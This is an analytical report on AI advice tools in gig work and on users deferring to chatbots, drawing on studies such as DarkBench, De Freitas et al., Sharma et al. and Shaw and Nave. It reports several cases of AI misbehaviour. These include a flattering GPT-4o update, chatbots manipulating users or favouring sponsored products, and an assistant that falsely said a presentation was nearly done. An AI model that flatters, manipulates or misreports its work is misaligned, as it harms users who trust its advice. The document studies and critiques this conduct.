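Donoghue is right that drivers need to know the consequences in advance, and that an explanation after deactivation comes too late. But it is less clear that complex software is to blame. The Amazon workers in Cheon and Erickson's study found their managers less predictable than the system. A company can also match drivers with passengers using complicated software and still publish a simple rule about refusals. Donoghue mentions a possible message telling drivers to accept 90% of trips between 4 and 7 pm to qualify for a bonus. A company could send that message before the shift and honor it.

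Foresight is also not enough to make refusal easy. The driver on the guarantee can predict to the cent what refusing would cost, and still takes a trip that loses money. This is consistent with Donoghue, who claims only that free choice requires foresight. But a company could provide that foresight in full and leave refusal just as expensive.

Another objection is that people who follow good advice because they trust it may lose no autonomy. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at making the best decision for a specified goal. A traveller who wants to catch a flight and trusts an accurate traffic forecast is still pursuing their own goal. By Donoghue's standard, the forecast even makes the traveller freer, because it helps them foresee what will happen if they leave later.

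This reply is convincing when the advice serves the person's own goal and the person can tell if it stops doing so. The New York couriers could compare the recommended orders, and their pay, with others on the list. Drivers on the Asian platform had less reason to trust the recommendations, because one that improved the system as a whole could still send a particular driver to the wrong place.

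## Whose goals does an assistant's guidance serve?

Ride-hail companies used to show drivers where demand was on a coloured map or in a text message. Some drivers can now ask a chatbot. Uber Assistant and Lyft's Earnings Assistant use AI to advise drivers on where and when to work, so they are both AI assistants and tools of algorithmic management. The companies that provide this advice also earn money from the work drivers do after receiving it.

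The companies behind general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude don't depend on their users' labour in this way. But they need income too, and some ways of earning it give them a reason to prefer one answer to another.

### What is Uber Assistant for?

OpenAI supplies the models behind Uber Assistant and described the assistant in a May 2026 article promoting its work with Uber (OpenAI, 2026). Drivers ask the assistant where to position themselves, whether the airport is worth the drive, whether to switch to deliveries at lunchtime, or why their earnings look different today. It uses data such as earnings trends and heatmaps to give short advice, and drivers can ask follow-up questions. Small, fast models sort the questions, and larger ones handle harder requests. Uber also screens questions and answers to enforce its policies and reduce invented facts.

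Dharmin Parikh, a director of product management at Uber, says the company wants to help drivers "make better decisions for themselves". He says that without the assistant, drivers need several hundred trips to learn how the platform works. Uber expected the assistant to appeal mainly to new drivers, but experienced drivers also kept returning to it. PhocusWire noted that Uber's chief executive was still calling it a pilot when the company reported its 2025 results. By May 2026, hundreds of thousands of US drivers had access to a test version.

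According to the same OpenAI article, Uber gains because drivers who receive useful recommendations come back, ask more questions and "spend more productive time on the platform". This can also be good for the driver. Suppose a driver is online for eight hours and has a passenger for five of them. If better advice raises the five hours to six, the driver and Uber both earn more. But if the driver stays online for ten hours to get the sixth hour with a passenger, Uber gains just as much, while the driver waits four hours instead of three. "More productive time" could describe either result, and OpenAI gives no figures on earnings or hours that would show which one occurred.

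### When one driver's best move is not the city's

Suppose 20 drivers are waiting downtown, where 18 passengers will request a ride in the next hour. Each ride pays the driver $20, and no driver has time for two, so a driver who stays will earn $18 on average. One more passenger is waiting in a suburb with no drivers. That ride pays $15, and getting there costs $3 in fuel, which leaves $12. One of the 20 drivers asks the assistant where to go.

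| | The driver stays | The driver goes to the suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings of the driver who asked | $18.00 | $12.00 |
| Expected earnings of each other driver | $18.00 | $18.95 |
| Earnings of all 20 drivers together | $360 | $372 |
| Passengers who get a ride | 18 | 19 |

The best advice for the driver who asked is to stay, but going would be better for everyone else, including Uber, which takes its share of an extra fare. An assistant that told the driver "there is a passenger waiting in the suburb" would be accurate, but the driver would lose $6 by acting on it.

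The company could remove the conflict by paying the driver to go. A 40% bonus on the suburban fare would make up the $6. With a larger bonus, going would be the better choice for the driver too, and the driver would not need to trust the company's motives. Lyft's "Turbo" bonuses work roughly like this, adding a percentage to fares at certain times and places.

Now suppose the tip is a good one. Five passengers at the airport will each pay a driver $40, and no drivers are there yet. If five of the 20 drivers go, they earn $40 each, and the other 15 can all find a $20 fare downtown. But if everyone hears about it, drivers have a reason to keep heading to the airport until there are ten there, when each can expect only $20. The 20 drivers would then earn $400 in total instead of $500, and five downtown passengers would be left without a ride.

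An assistant that sent exactly five drivers would therefore do better for drivers as a group than one that gave everybody the same honest answer. It would also give each of the five an advantage worth $20. Uber could choose the drivers who are nearest, who asked first or who accept the most requests. The last rule would turn good advice into a reward for compliance, and a driver who never received the advice would have no way of knowing it had been withheld.

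These numbers are invented, and OpenAI does not explain how Uber Assistant handles such conflicts. Often there will be no conflict, because the area with the greatest shortage of cars is also where an extra driver will earn the most.

### How far has Lyft got?

Lyft opened a waiting list for its Earnings Assistant on 28 April 2025. The Rideshare Guy's *Lyft Introducing A New AI Tool For Drivers "Earnings Assistant"* explains that drivers could ask for a plan for their next session, receive a reminder at each step, and get advice at any time on what to do next. Lyft based the advice on data such as airport arrivals, local events and Turbo times.

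Drivers had accepted more than 17,000 plans by late October, according to *New driver improvements to take your drive further*, a post by Lyft's head of driver experience (Bird, 2025). That is few for a company with over 330,000 drivers in its rewards tiers, and the figure doesn't show how many plans drivers rejected or abandoned halfway.

According to a 2026 Business Insider report, reposted by index.vn, Lyft's planning feature is available to drivers in the United States, while the company is still testing real-time guidance in a few cities. The assistant might suggest heading to a stadium as a concert ends, or finishing the day with a ride from the airport when arrivals peak. Lyft found that new drivers wanted help with planning, while experienced drivers were more interested in real-time tips.

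Drivers currently have to ask for a suggestion. Lyft is considering a version that would offer suggestions unprompted, for instance when a driver passes a busy event. Drivers might well find that convenient, but it would also let Lyft choose the timing. A driver who asks where to go next has already decided to keep working, while an unprompted suggestion about a nearby concert could reach someone who is heading home.

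Drivers have noticed the possible conflict of interest. In its review of Lyft's assistant, The Rideshare Guy, a site for gig drivers, asked whether the company might use the tool to move drivers wherever Lyft needed them. The reviewer, a veteran driver, gave Lyft the benefit of the doubt but noted that it had not promised higher earnings in its announcement. *Uber's AI Assistant*, the site's newsletter introducing a video on Uber's tool, raises the same suspicion. It advises drivers to treat the assistant as "a tool—not a boss" and warns that relying too heavily on its suggestions can reduce their profit.

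That is an opinion based on experience, and there seems to be no independent evidence that either assistant raises or lowers drivers' earnings or changes how often they refuse trips. A randomised trial could test for these effects if it counted unpaid waiting and fuel, and also followed drivers who did not get the assistant. In the airport example, the five drivers who receive the tip earn $20 more than the others, but that may be only because they reached the passengers first.

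### Amazon's advice to managers and drivers

In October 2025, Amazon announced Project Eluna, an assistant for its warehouse managers, who watch dozens of dashboards at once. Eluna uses a building's past and current data to predict bottlenecks, and managers can ask it where to move people to avoid one. Amazon describes Eluna as recommending actions, but Rogelberg (2025) wrote in *Amazon will give its delivery drivers AI-powered smart glasses* that it would "make decisions". Amazon planned to try it at a fulfilment centre in Tennessee over the 2025 holiday season, starting with package sorting. According to Supply Chain Dive, Amazon wants Eluna to later help plan maintenance and rotate workers between tasks to reduce strain.

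Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the pilot. In February 2026 it added a note to its announcement to say that it had stopped using Blue Jay, a robot it unveiled at the same time, but the note does not mention Eluna.

*Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem* (Fadilpasic, 2026) summarises a Business Insider investigation of an AI system that recommended staffing levels to Amazon's managers. The managers repeatedly overrode it because they thought it would leave their areas short of people. They complained that it missed context, such as which work was urgent, and some asked their superiors to switch off the staffing controls. Amazon concluded that the system could not deliver the expected benefits unless managers followed its recommendations.

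That may be true, but it would be true whether the recommendations were good or bad. The managers may also have had their own reasons, since a manager whose team has to hit a target benefits from a few extra people, while the company pays their wages. So the dispute was partly about whose goal the software should serve. A more accurate forecast would not have settled it, but Amazon could, by making the recommendations harder to override.

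Amazon's delivery drivers are getting glasses that guide them. Once the van is parked, a small display shows which packages to take and gives walking directions to the door. It can also warn of hazards such as a dog, and it switches off when the van moves. Amazon says hundreds of drivers tested early versions, and one reported feeling safer because he no longer had to look down at a phone.

*Amazon deploys thousands of smart glasses to delivery drivers* (Garland, 2026) reports that the company plans to deploy 5,000 pairs this year and more in 2027. *Amazon smart glasses will photograph homes, with no opt-out* (Constantin, 2026) gives a target of more than 20,000 drivers by the end of 2027. The glasses' cameras take a picture every few seconds while the driver is on foot, and Amazon uses the images to improve its maps. Drivers can turn the sensors off with a button.

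Amazon says that wearing the glasses is voluntary, both for drivers and for the contractors that employ them. Amazon executives told GeekWire's Todd Bishop that the glasses saved up to 30 minutes a shift in early tests, though they cautioned that the figure was preliminary. Rogelberg cites an average of about 27 deliveries an hour for an Amazon driver, so 30 minutes is enough time for 13 more. The glasses serve drivers as well as the company if drivers can use that time to finish early. But if Amazon lengthens the routes to match, a driver who prefers the phone will struggle to keep up and will have little real choice about wearing the glasses.

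### How do general-purpose assistants make money?

It is fairly easy to see what a company that runs a work platform wants, since it earns money when people complete trips or deliver parcels. But a company that sells a general-purpose assistant may earn money from users, advertisers, shops and employers, sometimes all at once.

**Subscriptions** give a company the weakest reason to steer its users. A subscriber pays the same each month however many questions they ask, while the company pays for the computing behind every answer. The most profitable subscriber therefore values the service enough to renew but rarely uses it. Uber, by contrast, earns nothing from a driver who isn't working.

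**Repeat use** still matters, because people tend to cancel what they don't use, and free users who often come back may start to pay. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it judged ChatGPT by whether people left having done what they came for, not by time spent or clicks. It also added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

A company can reward the wrong behaviour without intending to. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, partly using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users gave its answers. The new version flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Users in a small trial had liked it, which shows that users' immediate approval is a poor measure of how good advice is.

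Researchers have tested chatbots for behaviour that could keep people using them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulation, including favouring the developer's own products and encouraging users to see the chatbot as a friend. It found some form of manipulation in 48% of cases on average, with large differences between models. But the researchers wrote the prompts to bring out such behaviour, so the figure does not describe ordinary conversations. The models are also long out of date. The test did not measure how users react, and a chatbot that claims to be a friend may annoy people into leaving.

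*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined how popular companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In the paper's experiments, such replies kept people chatting for longer. Uber's old message urging drivers not to stop when demand was high worked in a similar way. However, companion apps sell company, so a long conversation is much closer to being the product than it is for an assistant that helps with a tax return.

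**Advertising** makes users' attention valuable in itself, since a longer conversation has room for more adverts. It could also influence the answers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT's free version and cheapest paid plan. It promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them affect what ChatGPT recommends. It also repeated that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The following month, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of adverts, arguing that they would give the company a reason to prolong conversations.

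OpenAI's promise is hard for a user to check. A user can ignore an advert for a hotel below an answer, but if the answer itself slightly favours that hotel, the user has no neutral answer to compare it with.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu et al., 2026) tested how models behave when a company's interest in sponsored products conflicts with the user's interest. Most models put the company first in at least some situations. 83% of the time, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. The study created these conflicts for the test, so the results show what a deployer could get a model to do, and they are not evidence that OpenAI or anyone else has broken a promise.

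**Commissions** reward sales, especially expensive ones. If two equally good hotels cost $100 and $120, and both pay the assistant's company 10%, the company earns $2 more when the user books the more expensive one, and the user loses $20. That gain could add up to a lot over millions of bookings, and few users would notice.

In September 2025, OpenAI launched a way to buy products inside ChatGPT and began charging shops a fee on those purchases. It said that the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But it also said that when several shops sold the same product, their ranking could depend partly on whether they had enabled the checkout feature, alongside price, quality and availability. OpenAI justified this by the convenience to users. Buying without leaving the chat is convenient, but OpenAI also had a financial interest in promoting it because it earned a fee on those purchases.

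A company can gain from an assistant's suggestions without changing any ranking. PhocusWire reports that Uber's ChatGPT integration now lets people look at its services during a conversation and then book in Uber's own app. A traveller who asks how to get to the airport may therefore find it easiest to book a car, even if the train is quicker.

**Employers** who buy assistants for their staff are in the position most like that of a work platform. The staff who use the assistant don't pay for it and usually can't cancel it. A supplier that wants the contract renewed has to satisfy the employer, who may care about output, costs or how many people use the tool. Amazon's staffing system is an internal example, since its success depended on savings for the company, and managers who disliked it couldn't replace it. Fadilpasic also mentions a 2026 survey by Section, an AI consulting firm, in which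 40% of rank-and-file employees said AI saved them no time.

Employees' goals and their employer's often coincide, and a firm is entitled to want its sales assistant to sell the firm's products. But an employee may never learn what instructions the employer has given the assistant, whereas OpenAI has made public promises about adverts. There seem to be no independent tests of whether workplace assistants steer staff. Testers would need to see the employer's instructions, which firms have little reason to publish.

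### Does competition keep the advice honest?

Companies can reasonably reply to much of this that bad advice drives people away. "If users don't trust the system, you lose them quickly," as Parikh says of Uber Assistant. Many drivers use both Uber and Lyft and can compare them, and a ChatGPT user who suspects a sponsored answer can put the same question to Claude in a few seconds. Anthropic's promise on adverts is also a way of competing, since it gives people who distrust adverts a reason to switch. A company that plans to last for years should therefore want to give advice its users will still be glad of later.

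This works less well when people can't tell that the advice was bad. In the earlier example, the assistant promised a passenger in the suburb, the passenger was there, and the driver earned $12 after fuel. The driver can't tell from the trip that staying downtown would have paid $18 on average, so they may well be pleased with the assistant and ask it again the next day.

Competition also does little about an interest that all competitors share. Uber and Lyft both need drivers spread across the city, so a driver who leaves one for the other faces the same conflict. The need for a good reputation has not always kept their claims about pay accurate either. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, complained that Lyft had advertised hourly earnings, such as up to $43 in Los Angeles, without disclosing that they came from its best-paid fifth of drivers. The figures overstated what most drivers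 made by as much as 30%. The complaint concerned adverts for new drivers, not the Earnings Assistant, but the assistant also gives new drivers an idea of what their next few hours could look like.

Drivers could ask a general-purpose assistant instead. OpenAI supplies models to Uber, and Anthropic has worked with Lyft on another assistant for drivers, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has much to gain from sending one car to the suburb. However, their own chatbots don't have data on how many drivers are already waiting at the airport. Uber and Lyft have that data, at least for their own drivers.

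## Why do people let general-purpose assistants decide for them?

A driver who asks Claude or ChatGPT whether to go to the airport can ignore the answer without losing pay, standing or future work. Most people who ask a chatbot about a job offer, a rash or a quarrel with a sister can ignore it just as freely. Since penalties can't explain why they follow its suggestions, the remaining explanation is that they rely on its judgment. They may do so because it is usually right or because they would rather not decide for themselves, and an observer may not be able to tell which.

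### What counts as letting an assistant decide?

The largest study of this question, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude on the consumer site Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors worked for Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for situational disempowerment, which they define as the extent to which people's beliefs about a situation are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

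Their example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort the person's view of reality by convincing them that the land is only scrub. It might distort their value judgement by leading them to rank jobs above wildlife when they don't really see it that way. It might also cause action distortion by drafting a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time.

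The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a user truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. They counted action distortion potential when users largely handed over actions that involve their values, such as deciding how to end a relationship, but not when users wanted technical or low-stakes help. They rated asking "should I send this now?" as mild, regularly handing over significant but isolated decisions as moderate, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life as severe.

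A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where the issue rarely arises, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest and summarised what it found. The researchers then grouped the summaries, which let them study patterns without reading people's chats.

Claude was therefore largely rating conversations with Claude. In a test against human raters, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human's. That is a generous standard on a four-level scale, because a rating of "moderate" counts as agreement whether the human chose mild, moderate or severe. The screening step also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

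### How common was it?

The table combines figures from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it. The last column covers conversations in which the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or judgement, or taken an action they regretted.

| Kind of distortion | Mild potential | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
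| Value judgement | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Action | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Action distortion potential was the rarest form at the severe level but the most common at the moderate level. People let an assistant make a few important decisions much more often than they let it direct most of their lives.

Actualised action distortion (the bottom right cell) appeared in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 in the sample. These were about 2% of the conversations with moderate or severe action distortion potential. Typically, the user had sent a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, then came back and said it had been a mistake. Some said "it wasn't me", or that they should have trusted their intuition.

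Sharma and colleagues consider this a lower bound, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But people also regret messages they wrote without help, so regret doesn't prove that the assistant displaced anyone's judgement.

The rates varied widely by subject. Software development accounted for about 40% of conversations and had very low rates. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, although a chart in Anthropic's summary puts this closer to 9.5%. The rate for healthcare and wellness was about 5%.

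Even a very low rate can affect many people. In Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026), 24% of respondents said they use chatbots daily. If all chatbots together had 100 million conversations a day, a volume Sharma and colleagues use as an illustration, the 0.018% rate for Claude would amount to 18,000 conversations a day. That rate may not hold for other assistants, which have different users and habits.

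### Scripts rather than orders

The most common mechanism of action distortion in the transcripts was complete scripting, in which Claude wrote something ready to use and the user apparently used it unchanged. Claude also frequently made a choice for the user or drew up a plan of action. Direct commands, such as "do this now", were among the less common mechanisms.

In one group of conversations, people asked Claude for romantic messages over 50 exchanges, or sometimes more than 100. Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying. The users sent the text with few or no changes and returned for the next instruction. Such requests were most often about personal relationships, followed by careers, and money also came up often.

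When an assistant writes a script for a user, it can decide a lot for them without telling them what to do. A person who asks what to reply to an ex-partner has usually assumed they will reply, and a good script makes them less likely to reconsider. The script also sets the tone, and may commit them to a meeting or an apology they had not thought much about.

Users nearly always asked Claude to decide for them, with requests like "what should I do" or "write this for me". They tended to accept the result, though they pushed back on scripts and plans somewhat more often than on Claude's moral verdicts. Anthropic concludes that people voluntarily ceded their judgement and Claude went along with it, rather than overriding them.

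This seems to describe the requests accurately, but it is also a convenient conclusion for the company. People who ask for a draft are not always asking the assistant to decide for them. Someone who wants help with a difficult letter to their father may expect the assistant to ask what they hope to achieve, but then accept the finished letter because it is already written.

Some users' choices are also less voluntary than others'. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The potential for distortion rose with users' vulnerability, emotional attachment to Claude, dependence on it and tendency to treat it as an authority. These are correlations, and people in a crisis have good reasons to seek more help, but someone too distressed to think clearly is also badly placed to judge a script.

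### Does reliance deepen with use?

Within a single conversation, users' reliance on Claude for actions was mostly stable. They came back with each new decision but did not usually hand over bigger and bigger ones, although a substantial number of conversations did escalate. In contrast, most conversations involving distorted beliefs became more extreme as they went on, with Claude confirming a suspicion and the user building on it.

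Sharma and colleagues could not follow the same user from one conversation to the next, so they would have missed any change that took weeks. To look further back, they used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. In this sample, moderate or severe potential became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had come out shortly before, but the increase took several months, so the new models probably don't explain all of it. People talked more about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. It is also possible that ordinary use changed little and only the rated sample did. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs down over broken code, so personal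 conversations make up more of the sample.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed the same 992 people for only five days. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked them to discuss relationship topics with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Participants became slightly more willing to take its advice with each session, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. They also felt closer to it and thought it more competent.

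By the end, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking people. The exception was the group whose chatbot drew on a long questionnaire about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's knowledge of them may have felt recognisably machine-like, which made it seem less like a substitute for a person.

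Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so we can't tell how these attitudes would have changed without one. The growing willingness to take advice may also have been sensible, since people who find an adviser useful should trust it more.

### What does approval reward?

Companies learn what users like partly from their ratings. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, for all three kinds of distortion. The share fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a script and regretted it, but it stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it.

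Users may simply like getting what they asked for, and a good draft deserves a thumbs up. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. They are still a cause for concern because of how developers have trained assistants:

1. People rate answers or choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second program, called a preference model, to predict those choices.
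3. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

Someone who asks an assistant to write a message to an ex-partner can rate it as soon as it appears, but may not learn until the next day that sending it was a mistake. If they don't come back to say so, only their approval goes into the training data.

A small preference can also have a large effect. Suppose an assistant writes the message immediately half the time, and otherwise first asks what the user wants to happen. Suppose also that 55% of users prefer the immediate message, and that the preference model has learned to score it slightly higher every time. If the system generates four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the user gets a question only when all four are questions, which happens about 6% of the time. The share of immediate messages therefore rises from 50% to 94%,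 although 45% of users would have preferred the question.

These numbers are invented, but Sharma and colleagues ran a similar test. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then used a preference model, trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best response from samples of different sizes. Choosing from more responses did not change the share of disempowering answers much.

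This preference model would therefore not have caused the jump to 94%, but it would not have corrected an existing tendency either. The program that graded the answers was also unreliable. It sometimes graded the same advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best", even though such a phrase does little to help a user who doesn't know best.

Approval probably isn't the whole explanation. Developers now also train assistants on written principles, and an assistant that simply did what users asked would produce plenty of scripts even without ratings. Anthropic says that sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) has declined in successive Claude models, but that reducing it further won't be enough because users take an active part in handing over their judgement.

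An assistant can also influence a decision by agreeing with the user. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, which Sharma and colleagues cite, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became less willing to repair the relationship. Cheng worries that AI makes it "really easy to avoid friction with other people", some of which is good for a relationship (Stanford, 2026). A user may leave such a conversation more certain of a decision that is partly the assistant's, even though the assistant seemed only to agree.

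### Do people act on the advice, and does it help?

Transcripts seldom show what people do after they close the chat. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

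In the control group, who chatted about hobbies, 59.5% said the same, which suggests that "following advice" included fairly minor actions, such as perhaps trying a new walking route. People also reported their own behaviour, and some may have wanted to please the researchers. The difference between the groups is better evidence that discussing a problem with the chatbot led people to act.

Participants did not become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose. Software rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and more than 60% of people said they had followed even advice that scored high on these measures. Among those with the most severe problems, the figure was 62%. Luettgau and colleagues say this may show that people misjudge when to rely on AI. But people with serious problems also have more reason to act, and the advice was rarely dangerous.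 Only 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and a filter stopped those from reaching anyone.

Whether the advice helped people is less clear. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the groups no longer differed. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than those who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so it may only mean that motivated people both act more and feel better.

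Talking about a hobby is pleasant, so it is a demanding comparison, and the benefits of a career decision may take longer than three weeks to appear. The trial also had no group that took the same problems to a friend or a professional. The trial shows that one short conversation can change what people say they do, but not that they would have decided better without it.

Giving the model personal information about the participant raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Akbulut and colleagues, however, found that after one session, people whose chatbot was instructed to personalise its answers were less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary one, though the gap narrowed over the week. Perhaps people find personalised answers intrusive when they have only just started using a chatbot.

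### What happens when the assistant is wrong?

High compliance is hard to interpret when the advice is mostly good, so two sets of experiments in 2026 planted wrong answers.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot that was secretly set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a confident explanation.

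In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people consulted an AI assistant on about half the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this uncritical acceptance "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from offloading, in which someone uses a tool, such as a calculator, to support their own reasoning.

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's effect on people's answers, because many would have given the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with one got 71% right when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 percentage points lower than people without one. Because the chatbot was right about half the time, people who had it averaged about 51%, slightly better than those who didn't. But their confidence rose by almost 12 points, about twice as much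 as their accuracy.

The gap between how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones is a better measure of judgement than compliance alone, because someone who accepted every answer would comply fully but have a gap of zero.

| Experiment and condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: in a laboratory | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
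| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| 3: no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| 3: bonus and immediate feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

The difference between the two conditions in the second experiment could be due to chance, but the effect in the third is much clearer. When people earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether they were right, they became better at telling good advice from bad. They rejected wrong advice about twice as often and followed correct advice slightly more often. The experiment combined the money and the feedback, so it can't show which mattered more.

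Even then, people followed most of the wrong answers. Some may have checked the explanation and found it convincing, in which case they made a mistake but didn't simply defer to the chatbot. The experiment recorded whether people followed the chatbot, but not how hard they thought first.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could answer or decline questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that the AI tool nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. When the AI's answer appeared on the screen unrequested, the share fell from 35% to 1%.

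People have little reason not to guess when a wrong answer carries no penalty, so some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Answering was then worthwhile only if they were more likely to be right than wrong. These participants asked for AI advice somewhat less often and answered more accurately than the others, but still rarely declined to answer. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average. They were right about 17% of the time and lost about 6 cents per question, whereas they would have gained almost 5 cents per answer if their confidence had been accurate.

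Answering was reasonable given what these people believed. Their mistake was to believe the tool, which was partly excusable because Marcoccia and colleagues had picked both the questions and a model that would fail on them. Several leading models often answered the same questions correctly, except for the hardest ones. People used to those models have learned from experience that a fluent answer is usually a good one.

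People don't accept all AI advice, however. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants were much less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when it came with poor reasons. This protects people from badly argued bad advice, but a chatbot can give good arguments for a wrong answer, as Shaw and Nave's did.

### Users who feel more capable

Regular users often describe this very differently. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the most common experience people described was a stronger sense that they could shape their own lives. The study followed 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025, most of whom used chatbots every day. The researchers collected video diaries from participants and interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours.

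Koh, in Singapore, knew nothing about support services for his autistic son and did not know what to ask. After using AI, he could test the expertise of the clinicians he met. Charmaine said AI helped her speak and write better at work and earn more. In cases like Koh's, the assistant makes a person less dependent on other experts. Counting how often people follow its advice would not measure that effect.

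Errors did not put these users off. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt it had helped her with more important things, including leaving a religious cult. Sal, a medical student whose chatbot had made up a figure in some investment advice, said he had never trusted it.

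This is a reasonable way to treat a useful but unreliable adviser, as long as people check what matters. Sal found the false figure only after a long exchange. Beacock and colleagues recruited mostly daily users, so their study probably left out people who had given up on chatbots after a bad mistake.

Beacock and colleagues distinguish feeling capable from being capable. They could not check most of the results people described, and they acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers. Like ride-hail drivers' reports of satisfaction, these accounts are good evidence of what people value but weaker evidence of how much control they have.

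The participants had doubts as well. Travis, who used AI to analyse data at work, caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". People with little confidence in their own judgement tended to defer more. Lila could stop whenever she liked, but didn't find it easy to see when she should. She often had ChatGPT revise the same work email again and again, because she assumed that anything it wrote would be better than her own version. Teddy, a confident salesman, easily saw when to stop and switched to another chatbot as soon as the first one got stuck.

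### When is reliance reasonable?

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as a problem in itself. In their view, people who have GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars have lost a skill but no power over where they go. The driver still chooses the destination and soon finds out if the route was bad. People can rely heavily on a tool in this way and still keep user authority, which is the effective power to set the goal, judge the options, refuse, change course and stop.

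People find it harder to keep control of a decision when they are unsure of their goal. Someone who asks for a message to an ex-partner may not know whether they want to make peace or get the last word. The assistant has heard only one side of the story, and the user will never see how a different message would have gone. Shaw and Nave's participants improved when they learned at once whether each answer was right, but people seldom get such feedback on questions about how to treat others.

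Relying on an adviser is therefore most reasonable when people have grounds to think it is good at the kind of question they are asking, and when they would notice if it got worse. Asking an assistant to word a complaint to an airline easily meets both conditions, but asking it to judge whether a partner is manipulative usually doesn't, however sensible the answer sounds.

People are entitled to leave decisions to others, and many seem to want to. Sharma and colleagues accept that users' approval could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Choosing to hand over a decision can also be an exercise of authority, and minor choices, such as where to eat, don't need much thought. But people must still be able to take back the decisions they hand over.

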